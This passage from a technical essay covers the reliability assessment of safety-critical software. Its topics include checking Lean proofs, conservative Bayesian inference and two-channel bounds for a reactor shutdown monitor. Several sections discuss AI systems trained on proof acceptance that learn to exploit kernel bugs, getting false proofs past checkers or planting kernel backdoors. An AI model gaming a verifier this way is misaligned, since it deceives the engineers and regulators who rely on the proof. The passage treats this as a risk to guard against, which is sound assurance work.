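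Very large proofs are harder to recheck. Con-leche rechecks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds. But de Moura warns that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest AI-written projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. The monitor's proof would be tiny by comparison.

### How to read "checked in Lean"

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, advises readers to ask four questions before they believe that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

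1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof rely only on the axioms that its authors declared?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

The first question concerns misformalised statements, which no kernel can detect. The second question can be hard to answer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he refused to comment until he had compiled it. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He recommends running unfamiliar code in an isolated environment (a sandbox), because code from an AI system could in theory delete a reader's files.

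The question about axioms matters because anyone can prove a theorem by adding it, or something that implies it, as an axiom. Lean can print the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can look for ones that do not belong.

In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland asked the same four questions about its own pages, which rest on 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others depended on an axiom that the pages had left out. The new axiom came from a change in the library's proof of a minor fact, and it was harmless because the theorems meant the same as before. The real errors were on the pages themselves, where thirteen statements claimed more than the files proved, a kind of error that no kernel can detect.

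Twenty-six files are far too few to estimate the chance of a rare event, but Paulson described the same pattern years ago, in a thread that Schmalz started on a mailing list for Isabelle users. He wrote that he had seen many pieces of work spoiled by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties, but never one spoiled by a soundness bug.

Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, worries that this experience no longer applies. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the Kepler proof took about 20 years of human work and ran to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. Nobody can read code as fast as AI systems now write it, so people depend on the kernel more than they used to.

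AI systems have helped to search Lean's kernel for bugs. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the debate, Hales also asks how anyone could show that these systems left no hidden flaw, or even a deliberate back door, while searching or fixing the kernel. A proof of the kernel's correctness is part of the answer, because it covers deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones, but AI systems wrote con-leche's proof too. Hales's concern is a reason for the monitor to include at least one kernel that people wrote and checked without much help from AI, and to keep older versions for comparison.

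### A bet on an undetected false proof

In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether an AI-written Lean proof would fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must claim a significant result and pass comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must discuss it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the formal statement, but it must take at least 48 hours to find.

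The specialist who expects this argues that companies will train AI systems on Lean proofs because acceptance is a convenient reward, and that systems trained this way often learn to cheat. De Moura similarly predicts in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". Breitner's experience is the main evidence against this, but it covers only what he has seen so far, and a system could learn to exploit a kernel during training without anyone outside the company knowing.

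The other specialist also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks that experts would notice. An exploit has to leave traces in the exported proof term, which experts can examine without running any of the attacker's code. They can also convert suspicious definitions back into ordinary source code and check whether Lean still accepts them. The definition behind the false Collatz disproof fails this test, because the part of Lean that processes source code rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

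An even bet between two people suggests only that one puts the chance above 50% and the other below, which doesn't give the assessor a usable probability. The outcome wouldn't settle how reliable the kernel is either, because the bet could also be won with a misstated theorem. But both sides accept that a capable AI system might try to get a false proof through, and they disagree mainly about whether people would catch it. Hundreds of mathematicians would look for the trick in a proof of a famous conjecture, whereas the monitor's proof may have only a handful of readers, all of whom expect it to be correct.

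### Revising the figure of 10⁻⁵

For an honest proof, Mathlib offers better evidence than any count of bugs. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales, and older kernels with known soundness bugs accepted most of them. Con-leche has since checked the whole library, and de Moura does not report that it rejected anything. If none of 300,000 theorems depended on a kernel bug, then the true rate is probably below

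3 ÷ 300,000 = 10⁻⁵,

with 95% confidence. This matches Rushby's figure, although he chose it without any such data.

The calculation treats the theorems as independent, but many of them build on one another. It also applies to a single theorem of the kind found in Mathlib, so if the monitor's proof consists of a hundred smaller theorems, the upper limit for the whole proof is 10⁻³. But the true rate may well be zero, and the engineers can run their proof through nanoda and con-leche in a few minutes. After that, 10⁻⁵ is a reasonable figure for an honest proof, and the monitor's probability of imperfection stays at about 2 × 10⁻³.

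The Mathlib evidence is of no use if an AI system searched for the proof and nobody reviewed it. Mathlib's contributors were trying to write valid proofs, so their record is not evidence of what a system would do if it were trying only to get past the kernel. In the invented example, the chance that an accepted proof was false came to 8%, and the other doubts about the monitor and its sensors raise the total to about 8.6%. Multiplying this by the controller's 10⁻³ gives a result 860 times the plant's target. Almost all of it comes from the proof checker, which Rushby considered the least of the hazards.

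The engineers can lower the estimate by reducing either the chance that the theorem is false or the chance that a false proof gets past the kernels. Testing the monitor on every combination of three temperature readings would expose most ways in which the code could break its specification. Suppose this reduces the chance of a false theorem from 10% to 1%, and that one in ten searches for an exploit would get a false proof past all of Lean's kernels, including the current versions. Of 1,000 such monitors, 990 would meet their specification, and about one of the other ten would have a false proof accepted. The chance that an accepted proof is false would then be about 10⁻³. To get to 10⁻⁵ without more testing, the engineers would have to believe that no more than about one search in a thousand would succeed, and no evidence yet supports a number that low.

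It would be simpler to ensure that the proof does not exploit a kernel bug. The known ways of exploiting the kernel bugs in the official August list involve metaprogramming, which a proof about a few lines of code does not need. The engineers can forbid metaprogramming and steps that depend on running compiled programs, and they can read the whole proof themselves. De Moura rightly refuses to make Lean's soundness depend on such restrictions, because an attacker could ignore them, but an assessor who has the files can check whether the engineers followed them.

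If they did, the assessor can use 10⁻⁵. If they relied on an unreviewed search but tested the monitor and ran every kernel, 10⁻³ is more defensible, and the monitor's probability of imperfection rises to about 3 × 10⁻³. With the allowance for sensor errors, the provisional figure for the plant rises from 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 42 times the target.

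## Turning partial beliefs and failure-free running into a conservative figure

So far, every figure for the monitor rests on judgement about its proof and its surroundings. Once the monitor has handled some demands without failing, the assessor should be able to lower the estimate. The usual method is *Bayesian inference*, which starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes before seeing the evidence. It then shifts belief towards the possibilities that made the evidence likely. After 1,000 demands without a failure, for example, a pfd of one in ten is no longer credible, and a pfd of one in a million is more credible than before.

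Assessors can rarely supply a full prior, which assigns a probability to every range of pfds. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they state only one or two beliefs, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. They then use the worst answer that any prior fitting those beliefs could give.

### Why assessors rarely have a full prior

People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that experts in critical software have no such training. These experts assess few products, rarely see one with a pfd near 1, and never learn the true pfd of a very reliable one.

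The missing detail matters because the chance of failure on the next demand is the average of all the pfds the assessor considers possible, weighted by belief. A small belief in a large pfd can dominate this average. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts to assess a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the pfd was below 10⁻², but their answers implied an average pfd of 10⁻².

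The licensing of Sizewell B shows how assessors coped without a formal method. The primary protection system originally needed a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and the experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, at one stage people seemed to reason that they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, so they could claim 10⁻³ and treat it as certain. Nobody said how confident "fairly confident" was, or what happened to the remaining doubt. (Extensive testing after the licence was granted did support 10⁻³.)

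### The worst case before any testing

Suppose the assessor has doubt x that the pfd is below y, and will say nothing more. The worst prior that fits puts all the favourable belief at y, the highest value it allows, and all the doubt at 1, a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

To support 10⁻³ from a claim of 10⁻⁴, this total has to be no more than 10⁻³, so

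x ≤ (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁴) ÷ (1 − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴.

The reasoning at Sizewell B is therefore valid only for an assessor who is at least 99.91% confident of 10⁻⁴. An assessor who is 99% confident can claim no better than about 10⁻². Being 99% confident of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁴ barely helps, because the 1% doubt remains. Bloomfield and colleagues published this bound in 2007. When the claim is perfection, y is zero and the bound is x, which is the rule that the monitor's chance of failure is at most its probability of imperfection.

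Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be of much practical use. It assumes that the system fails on every demand if the belief about it is wrong, but a handful of successful tests rules that out. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure is about 0.0105 before any tests and 0.00057 after only 50 failure-free demands. It approaches 0.0005 with further failure-free tests.

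The conservative figure never falls below 0.0005, even after a billion successes. The expert has said only that the pfd is probably below that value, and a prior with most of its probability at exactly 0.0005 still fits that statement. The expert could add a belief about some much smaller pfd, but people are notoriously bad at judging such extremes. Bishop and colleagues think, as Littlewood did, that real experts would be more comfortable giving a probability of perfection.

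### Predicting the next n demands

Strigini and Povyakalo worked out what follows if the assessor states only a probability of perfection, p. Suppose first that an imperfect monitor would have a pfd of θ, so its chance of completing n demands without failure is s = (1 − θ)ⁿ. By Bertolino and Strigini's formula, the chance of no failure is p + (1 − p)s over n demands and p + (1 − p)s² over 2n.

Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a monitor that has survived n demands will survive another n. The chance that it fails at least once is what remains:

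P(failure in the next n) = (1 − p) × s(1 − s) ÷ [p + (1 − p)s].

The assessor doesn't know θ, and so takes the value that makes this as large as possible. If θ is close to 1, an imperfect monitor would have failed already, so a monitor with a clean record is almost certainly perfect. If θ is close to 0, even an imperfect monitor will probably survive. The worst value lies between, where s = √p ÷ (1 + √p), and the chance of failure there is

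(1 − √p) ÷ (1 + √p).

For p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the worst θ is about one in 1,400, just small enough for the monitor to have a fair chance of passing 1,000 tests.

An assessor might spread belief over a range of pfds for an imperfect monitor, rather than hold a single θ. Then s and s² are replaced by their averages over the range, and the average of s² is at least the square of the average of s. Spreading the belief therefore makes future survival more likely for the same past record, so the single value is the worst case over all priors.

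| Prior probability of perfection (p) | Worst-case chance of failure in n demands, no record | Same, after n failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.6% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.25% |

When p is close to 1, the last column is about a quarter of 1 − p, so a failure-free record as long as the period ahead cuts the assessor's doubt by a factor of about four. A longer record cuts it much further. For example, if a protection system with a p of 0.9 passes 1,000 tests and then faces 100 demands in its life, the formula for unequal periods gives at least a 99.6% chance that it will meet all of them without failure.

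### Why long predictions need some belief in perfection

The top row of the table is for an assessor who rules out perfection and states no other belief. This assessor can't say how unlikely it is that the clean record was pure luck. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who gave even odds of repeating a clean record, was less pessimistic only because the two researchers chose a particular prior to represent having no opinion.

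A belief in perfection solves the problem for long periods because the worst-case chance of survival never falls below p. Bertolino and Strigini's figures for cars showed that a belief that the pfd is low is not enough.

This approach also works for shorter predictions, and Rushby and colleagues apply it to aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights when they wrote, but flight tests before certification might total about a thousand, far too few to support a prediction for the life of a fleet. They suggest that certifiers need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. With p at 0.9 and a fleet of constant size, the worst-case chance of failure is 2.6% in the second period and about 0.4% in the tenth, after nine failure-free periods.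 Bishop and others have since formalised the idea for self-driving cars, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes.

A certifier who does this accepts some risk at each stage, and at the first stage can rely only on the flight tests and the belief in perfection.

### Priors that only look pessimistic

An assessor who chooses a prior that seems pessimistic, instead of searching for the worst case, can get a figure far below it. A common choice treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely if the system is imperfect, so that an imperfect system fails on half of all demands on average. Strigini and Povyakalo call this deceptive. Nearly all the imperfect systems in such a prior would fail within a few tests, so a short failure-free record makes them very unlikely, and the assessor soon becomes very confident.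 With p at 0.5 and 1,000 failure-free demands, this prior gives a 0.05% chance of a failure in the next 1,000, compared with 17% in the worst case.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that no single prior is the worst for every question, and gives a case in which reusing one produces an optimistic answer. For example, an assessor who has a conservative chance of failure for the next demand can't raise the matching chance of success to the power of 100 and call the result conservative for 100 demands. The assessor has to redo the calculation for 100 demands, starting with the choice of prior.

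### Raising p with a clean record

The figures above lower the chance of failure without changing the assessor's initial probability of perfection. A long record without failures seems like evidence for a higher p, which would also help in the two-channel calculation.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, found that the worst case hardly moves. Suppose the assessor believes in perfection with probability p and has doubt x that the pfd is below y. After n failure-free demands, the probability of perfection is at least

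p ÷ [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ].

This bound cannot rise above p ÷ (1 − x), however large n becomes. If p is 90% and x, the doubt that the pfd is below 0.001, is 5%, the limit is 94.7%. Testing eliminates the 5% of belief in larger pfds, but it can't distinguish perfection from the other 5%, which could all belong to a very small pfd.

To get further, the assessor has to rule out some priors as unreasonable. Zhao and colleagues argue that hardly anyone has grounds for concentrating belief on one particular non-zero pfd, such as 0.1234, so belief about an imperfect system should follow a smooth curve. They illustrate this with the Beta family, a flexible set of curves between 0 and 1. They also exclude the U-shaped curves in this family, which concentrate belief at both ends.

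| What the assessor accepts | After 1,000 demands | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only p = 90% and the 5% doubt | 92.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Also a Beta curve | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Also no U-shape | 95.7% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

One objection is that the assessor adds beliefs until the answer looks good. Zhao and colleagues agree that doing this after the tests would be improper, and say the assessor must exclude unreasonable priors beforehand, for reasons that would hold for any similar system. They also concede that a regulator might reject the Beta family, and that they don't know how much the result depends on it.

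The last row of the table is hard to defend for the shutdown monitor. Faults with rare triggers, such as a counter that overflows after 200 days, are the most likely to survive a proof and a test campaign. An assessor who excludes priors with a lot of belief very close to zero excludes exactly these faults.

### Raising p with the record of similar products

Companies often cite the success of their earlier systems as a reason to trust a new one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) turned this argument into a calculation in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. Like Rushby, they treat each product as a random draw from the products that one development process could produce. The process has an unknown probability of producing a perfect product, and the failure-free records of earlier products are evidence about that probability.

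When the assessor states only a few beliefs, failure-free running can increase the worst-case doubt. In one example, the assessor has a 5% doubt that the process produces perfect products at least 90% of the time, and states one further belief about imperfect products that pass their tests. After ten earlier products have all run without failure, the worst-case doubt rises to 5.7%. The most pessimistic explanation of these records is that the process makes very reliable products but slightly fewer than 90% of them are perfect, and each new success makes this explanation more credible.

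The assessor has to specify more to get a useful answer. Zhao and colleagues ask for a second belief about how often the process achieves perfection, and a firm upper limit on the chance that a product is imperfect but still passes its tests. The result is very sensitive to this limit. If the limit is just under 1%, ten clean products reduce the 5% doubt to 2.1%, and fifty reduce it to 0.05%. If the limit is just under 10%, ten clean products again increase the doubt.

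Evidence from more products reduces doubt much more than longer records do. In a simplified version of the model, fifty products with 10,000 failure-free demands each reduced the 5% doubt to about 0.05%. Ten products with a million failure-free demands each reduced it only to 2.1%, despite twenty times as many demands in total.

Few companies have built fifty similar safety systems, and similarity is a demanding requirement. The argument is most convincing when one team builds a line of related products with the same tools and under the same pressures. It is much weaker for all the products that followed a particular standard, because the assessor may know of differences between their makers or may have unknowingly picked the successful ones. A company can instead count one product installed at many plants, but this gives the chance that the product is perfect at a randomly chosen plant,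 which does not fit the two-channel calculation for a particular plant.

These examples concern a 90% probability of perfection, but the monitor's assessor has assumed 99.8%. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence from a track record alone would take about 1,500 similar monitors, all known to be perfect. No maker of shutdown monitors will have such a record, so the assessor has to base the figure on the proof and the other checks.

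### A general solution

Researchers previously had to find the worst prior separately for each combination of beliefs and evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a whole class of these problems at once. The "collection" is the set of priors that fit the assessor's beliefs, each of which gives its own answer. The assessor divides the possible pfds into any number of intervals and gives a probability for each. The solution gives the worst-case chance of surviving the next m demands after any number of successes and failures. Strigini and Povyakalo's result is a special case of this solution.

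The worst prior always concentrates belief on a few points, most of them at the ends of intervals. The stated probabilities represent the assessor's beliefs, and this prior is only the least favourable one consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad do not suggest that anyone should believe only four or five pfds are possible. As the assessor adds intervals, the worst case approaches the answer that a full prior would give, so the gap between the two measures how much the unstated detail matters.

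They illustrate this with the prior that treats all pfds as equally likely. Under that prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for about 99% confidence of surviving the next 46. An assessor who states only the prior's probabilities for three intervals, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, needs 46,861 for the same confidence. Nine tenths of that testing therefore makes up for details of the prior that the assessor did not want to vouch for. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

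### Is the answer too pessimistic to use?

Conservative results can be so pessimistic that a good system fails its assessment. Salako and Muhammad discuss an extreme case in which a system has failed once and the assessor has stated probabilities for only two intervals. The worst-case chance of future success is then zero, even after millions of successes. They consider blaming the method misguided, because the assessor has said nothing that rules out a very unreliable system. The remedy is to find evidence for a stronger belief. Zhao and colleagues accept that some operators will be disappointed and see no way to avoid it.

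The results also depend heavily on p. When the future period is as long as the past one, the worst-case chance of failure is about a quarter of 1 − p, so an assessor who understates the doubt tenfold understates the answer tenfold. Conservative inference protects against a bad guess about how an imperfect system behaves, but not against a value of p that is too high. Strigini and Povyakalo's reply is limited but fair. They say that anyone with strong reasons for a particular prior should use it, and that comparing the result with the worst case will show how much the prediction depends on that prior. A regulator can make the same comparison when a company presents an optimistic figure.

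A single failure invalidates the argument, since a system that has failed is not perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage. When a product reputed to be free of design faults has a failure that a design fault may have caused, engineers normally withdraw it and either repair it or show that the cause lay elsewhere. A repaired product is a new product, so the assessor needs a new prior for it.

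The model of similar products may also be impractical, because it needs seven numbers from the assessor. One reviewer of the 2018 paper compared it to the logic behind program proofs, which some developers still called unusable after fifty years while others used it routinely. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company and its regulator could agree on three of the numbers early and negotiate over the rest. That would at least show them where they disagree, though in one of Zhao and colleagues' examples the final doubts ranged from 0.05% to 11%, largely because of disagreement about one number, the upper limit.

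### The monitor after 30,000 tests

The monitor's probability of imperfection is 2 × 10⁻³, so p is 0.998. Suppose the monitor now passes the three-week campaign of 30,000 simulated demands.

For a single future demand, the worst θ is about 1/n, and when p is close to 1 the chance of failure is at most about

0.37 × (1 − p) ÷ n.

With n = 30,000, this is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The plant is in danger only if both the controller and the monitor fail, which can't happen more often than the monitor fails. By this calculation, the monitor alone would meet the plant's target of 10⁻⁷.

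The calculation assumes that the tests would reveal any fault that matters, but the test oracle may share the specification's mistakes. Suppose the assessor thinks that the tests would miss a tenth of the possible faults, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the total doubt. (This share is invented.) The tests also supply temperatures directly to the monitor, so they say nothing about its sensors. The contributions to the plant's chance of failure are then as follows, with the provisional multiplication by the controller's 10⁻³ wherever the tests don't help:

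| Source of doubt | Before the tests | After 30,000 failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faults the tests could reveal | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Faults the tests would miss | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sensor errors | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total falls from 32 times the target to 14 times. More tests of the same kind would hardly change it, because the faults they could reveal now contribute less than 2% of the total. The campaign also makes the origin of the proof less important, because tests can expose most code that breaks its specification. If the engineers had relied on an unreviewed AI search, with a probability of imperfection of 3 × 10⁻³, the total after the tests would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

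These figures assume that demands are independent, which *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes, and that nobody changes the software.

Real demands could reveal the faults that the simulated ones miss, because the plant itself shows whether a shutdown was needed. By the same formula, the monitor would have to handle about 370 real demands without failing before those demands gave a better figure than the 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the table. At two demands a year, that would take one plant about 185 years. A hundred plants with the same monitor and similar demands could reach that number in less than two years, if their operators recorded every demand and shared the results.

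## Adding a backup: the two-channel calculation

The assessor has been multiplying the controller's pfd of 10⁻³ by the monitor's probability of imperfection, as Littlewood proposed for Sizewell B. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs would be a mistake, because programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Rushby proved that the multiplication is safe when one of the figures is a probability of imperfection. But their formula also has a term for errors that make both channels fail at once, and in the running example that term is larger than everything else.

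### Separate programs, shared failures

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each answer. This should give very high reliability if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th version.

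Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, we would expect only about 127 inputs with multiple failures.

Some pairs were much worse than this average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those. A two-channel system built from this pair would have had a pfd of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, whereas multiplying the two failure rates gives 3 × 10⁻⁷, about a thousand times too low. Other pairs failed together about as often as expected by chance.

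About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and many of these shared mistakes were subtle errors of reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which researchers had already debugged in an earlier experiment.

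The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations based on independence can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique never works. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. The question matters again because AI systems have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how people have started experimenting with them.

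Teams that never communicate can still produce programs that fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave the first mathematical model of this. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular demand. Two programs written independently both fail on that demand with probability θ². Averaged over all demands,

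P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The simple product is right only if the variance is zero, meaning every demand is equally hard. Suppose that 99 demands in 100 never cause a failure and the hundredth causes one program in ten to fail. The average program then has a pfd of 10⁻³. Both programs in a pair fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴ of demands, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ that independence would give. When the first program fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail too.

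Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that use different methods and may find different demands hard. The covariance between the two teams' difficulties then replaces the variance. This covariance could be negative, and the pair would then do better than independence predicts. But Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no way to claim this with high confidence for a particular system (*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, 2013). Butler and Finelli also argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable programs.

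A second program usually helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* reports clear evidence of some improvement over a single version, but no agreement on how much. The assessor therefore can't calculate the combined pfd of two ordinary programs from their separate pfds.

### Why a possibly perfect backup is different

Call the controller channel A and the monitor channel B. Suppose for now that the assessor knows A's pfd, pA, and B's probability of imperfection, pB. Either channel can make the plant safe, which leaves only one dangerous combination:

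| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | Possibly unsafe |

The chance of a system failure on a random demand is therefore

P(system fails) = P(system fails if A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).

An imperfect monitor may still work on this particular demand, but Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically set the first factor to 1. This leaves

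P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails if B is imperfect) × pB.

Knowing that B is imperfect does not help anyone to predict whether A will fail on this demand, so the remaining conditional probability is simply pA. The result is

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

The derivation needs four assumptions:

- Either channel can make the plant safe on its own, with almost no shared machinery that could fail separately.
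- A perfect B never fails. This is true by definition, provided that "failure" means what it should mean for the plant.
- An imperfect B fails whenever A does. This is almost certainly false, but it can only make the answer too high.
- B's imperfection is no guide to whether A fails on this demand.

The last assumption is the most important, and it would be false if "imperfection" were replaced by "failure". If B *fails* on a demand, the demand is probably hard, and A is more likely to fail too. But B's *imperfection* is a property of its whole design and is the same for every demand. Someone who learns that the monitor's specification contains a mistake still can't tell whether a particular demand is hard. The monitor's only fault might affect exactly the demands on which the controller fails, but the third assumption already allows for that coincidence.

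Imagine 1,000 plants, each with its own controller and monitor, where two of the monitors are imperfect. Each plant faces 1,000 demands, and its controller fails on one of them. The monitor catches that failure in 998 plants but may miss it in the other two, so there are at most two system failures in a million demands, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per demand. This bound is the product of the controller's pfd (10⁻³) and the monitor's probability of imperfection (2 × 10⁻³).

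The theorem does not cover failures that vary from one demand to the next, such as sensor errors. Multiplying the allowance for these failures by the controller's pfd therefore depends on a separate assumption that the two sets of sensors fail independently. For the same reason, the assessor could not multiply the monitor's tested failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ by the controller's 10⁻³ to get an even smaller number.

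The theorem also doesn't help when both channels are too complex to be perfect. For such systems, Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* starts from the assessor's probability that the channels fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Uncertainty about both channels

In practice, the assessor knows neither pA nor pB and has to average their product over all the values that seem possible. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent. Littlewood and Rushby explain why these beliefs may not be. An assessor who sees the controller fail in testing may wonder whether its developers understood the requirements, and so begin to doubt the monitor too.

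The effect can be large. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that pA and pB are both 10⁻³, but sees a 1% chance that a shared confusion has made both 0.1. The average of each is then about 2 × 10⁻³, and multiplying the averages gives 4 × 10⁻⁶. The average of the product is 10⁻⁴, about 25 times larger.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by means of the common-cause doubt, C. They assume that if an error affects both channels, the controller always fails and the monitor is certainly imperfect. The bound becomes

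P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

Here PA is the assessor's probability that the controller fails on a demand, and PB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, in both cases if there is no common error. Since C is small, the assessor can use the simpler and slightly more pessimistic

C + PA × PB.

This works only if C is large enough to account for all the dependence between the assessor's beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby argue that hard demands can't create such dependence. The proof covers every demand equally, so learning that the controller handles some kinds of demand poorly gives an assessor no reason to doubt the proof. They conclude that any dependence must come from something the channels share, such as a sensor or an interpretation of the requirements.

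The argument is persuasive for total misunderstandings of the requirements but weaker for a shared problem that makes both channels somewhat worse, such as an overworked safety team. In the example with a 1% chance of shared confusion, C would have to be about 10⁻⁴, so the assessor should try a few such scenarios before choosing a smaller value.

### A better proof hardly changes the total

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for the main channel and 10⁻² for the backup's probability of imperfection. This gives

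10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

With Rushby's total of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the monitor instead of 10⁻², the result becomes

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁵.

The backup's figure has improved by a factor of almost fifty, but the total has only halved. The later estimates for the shutdown monitor show the same pattern:

| Basis for the backup's figure | Contribution without C | Total with C = 10⁻⁵ |
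|---|---|---|
| Littlewood and Rushby's example | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Revised estimates, with sensor errors | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The same after 30,000 clean tests | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rushby's figures for the proof | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A monitor that is certainly perfect | 0 | 10⁻⁵ |

The monitor is still well worth having, because without it the plant would depend on the controller's 10⁻³. But no improvement to the monitor can bring the total below 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times the plant's target. With Rushby's figures, a proof ten times better would reduce the total by less than 2%, while halving C would nearly halve it. The engineers would gain more by having independent experts check what the plant needs than by improving the proof.

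### Claim limits

The suggested value of C comes from British practice. According to Littlewood and Rushby, UK assessors commonly impose a *claim limit*, refusing to accept a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, whatever the evidence. The recommended limit for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby interpret these limits as a judgment that some doubt will always remain about the safety requirements and about hazards common to all channels.

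C has to cover true common-cause failures and any other connection between the assessor's beliefs about the two channels. Littlewood and Rushby think that 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for the common-cause failures, since the channels share little machinery and take their requirements directly from the safety case. An assessor with a demanding target will be tempted to lower C accordingly. But if C covers only the common failures that someone has identified, the remaining dependence goes back into PA and PB, and multiplying them is no longer justified.

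Sizewell B's primary protection system is complex partly because, besides shutting down the reactor, it tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. Nobody therefore thought it plausible to claim that its software was free of faults. Littlewood's argument supports multiplying the primary system's 10⁻³ by the simpler secondary system's 10⁻⁴, but adding C, at 10⁻⁵, brings the total to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times the 10⁻⁷ required for the station.

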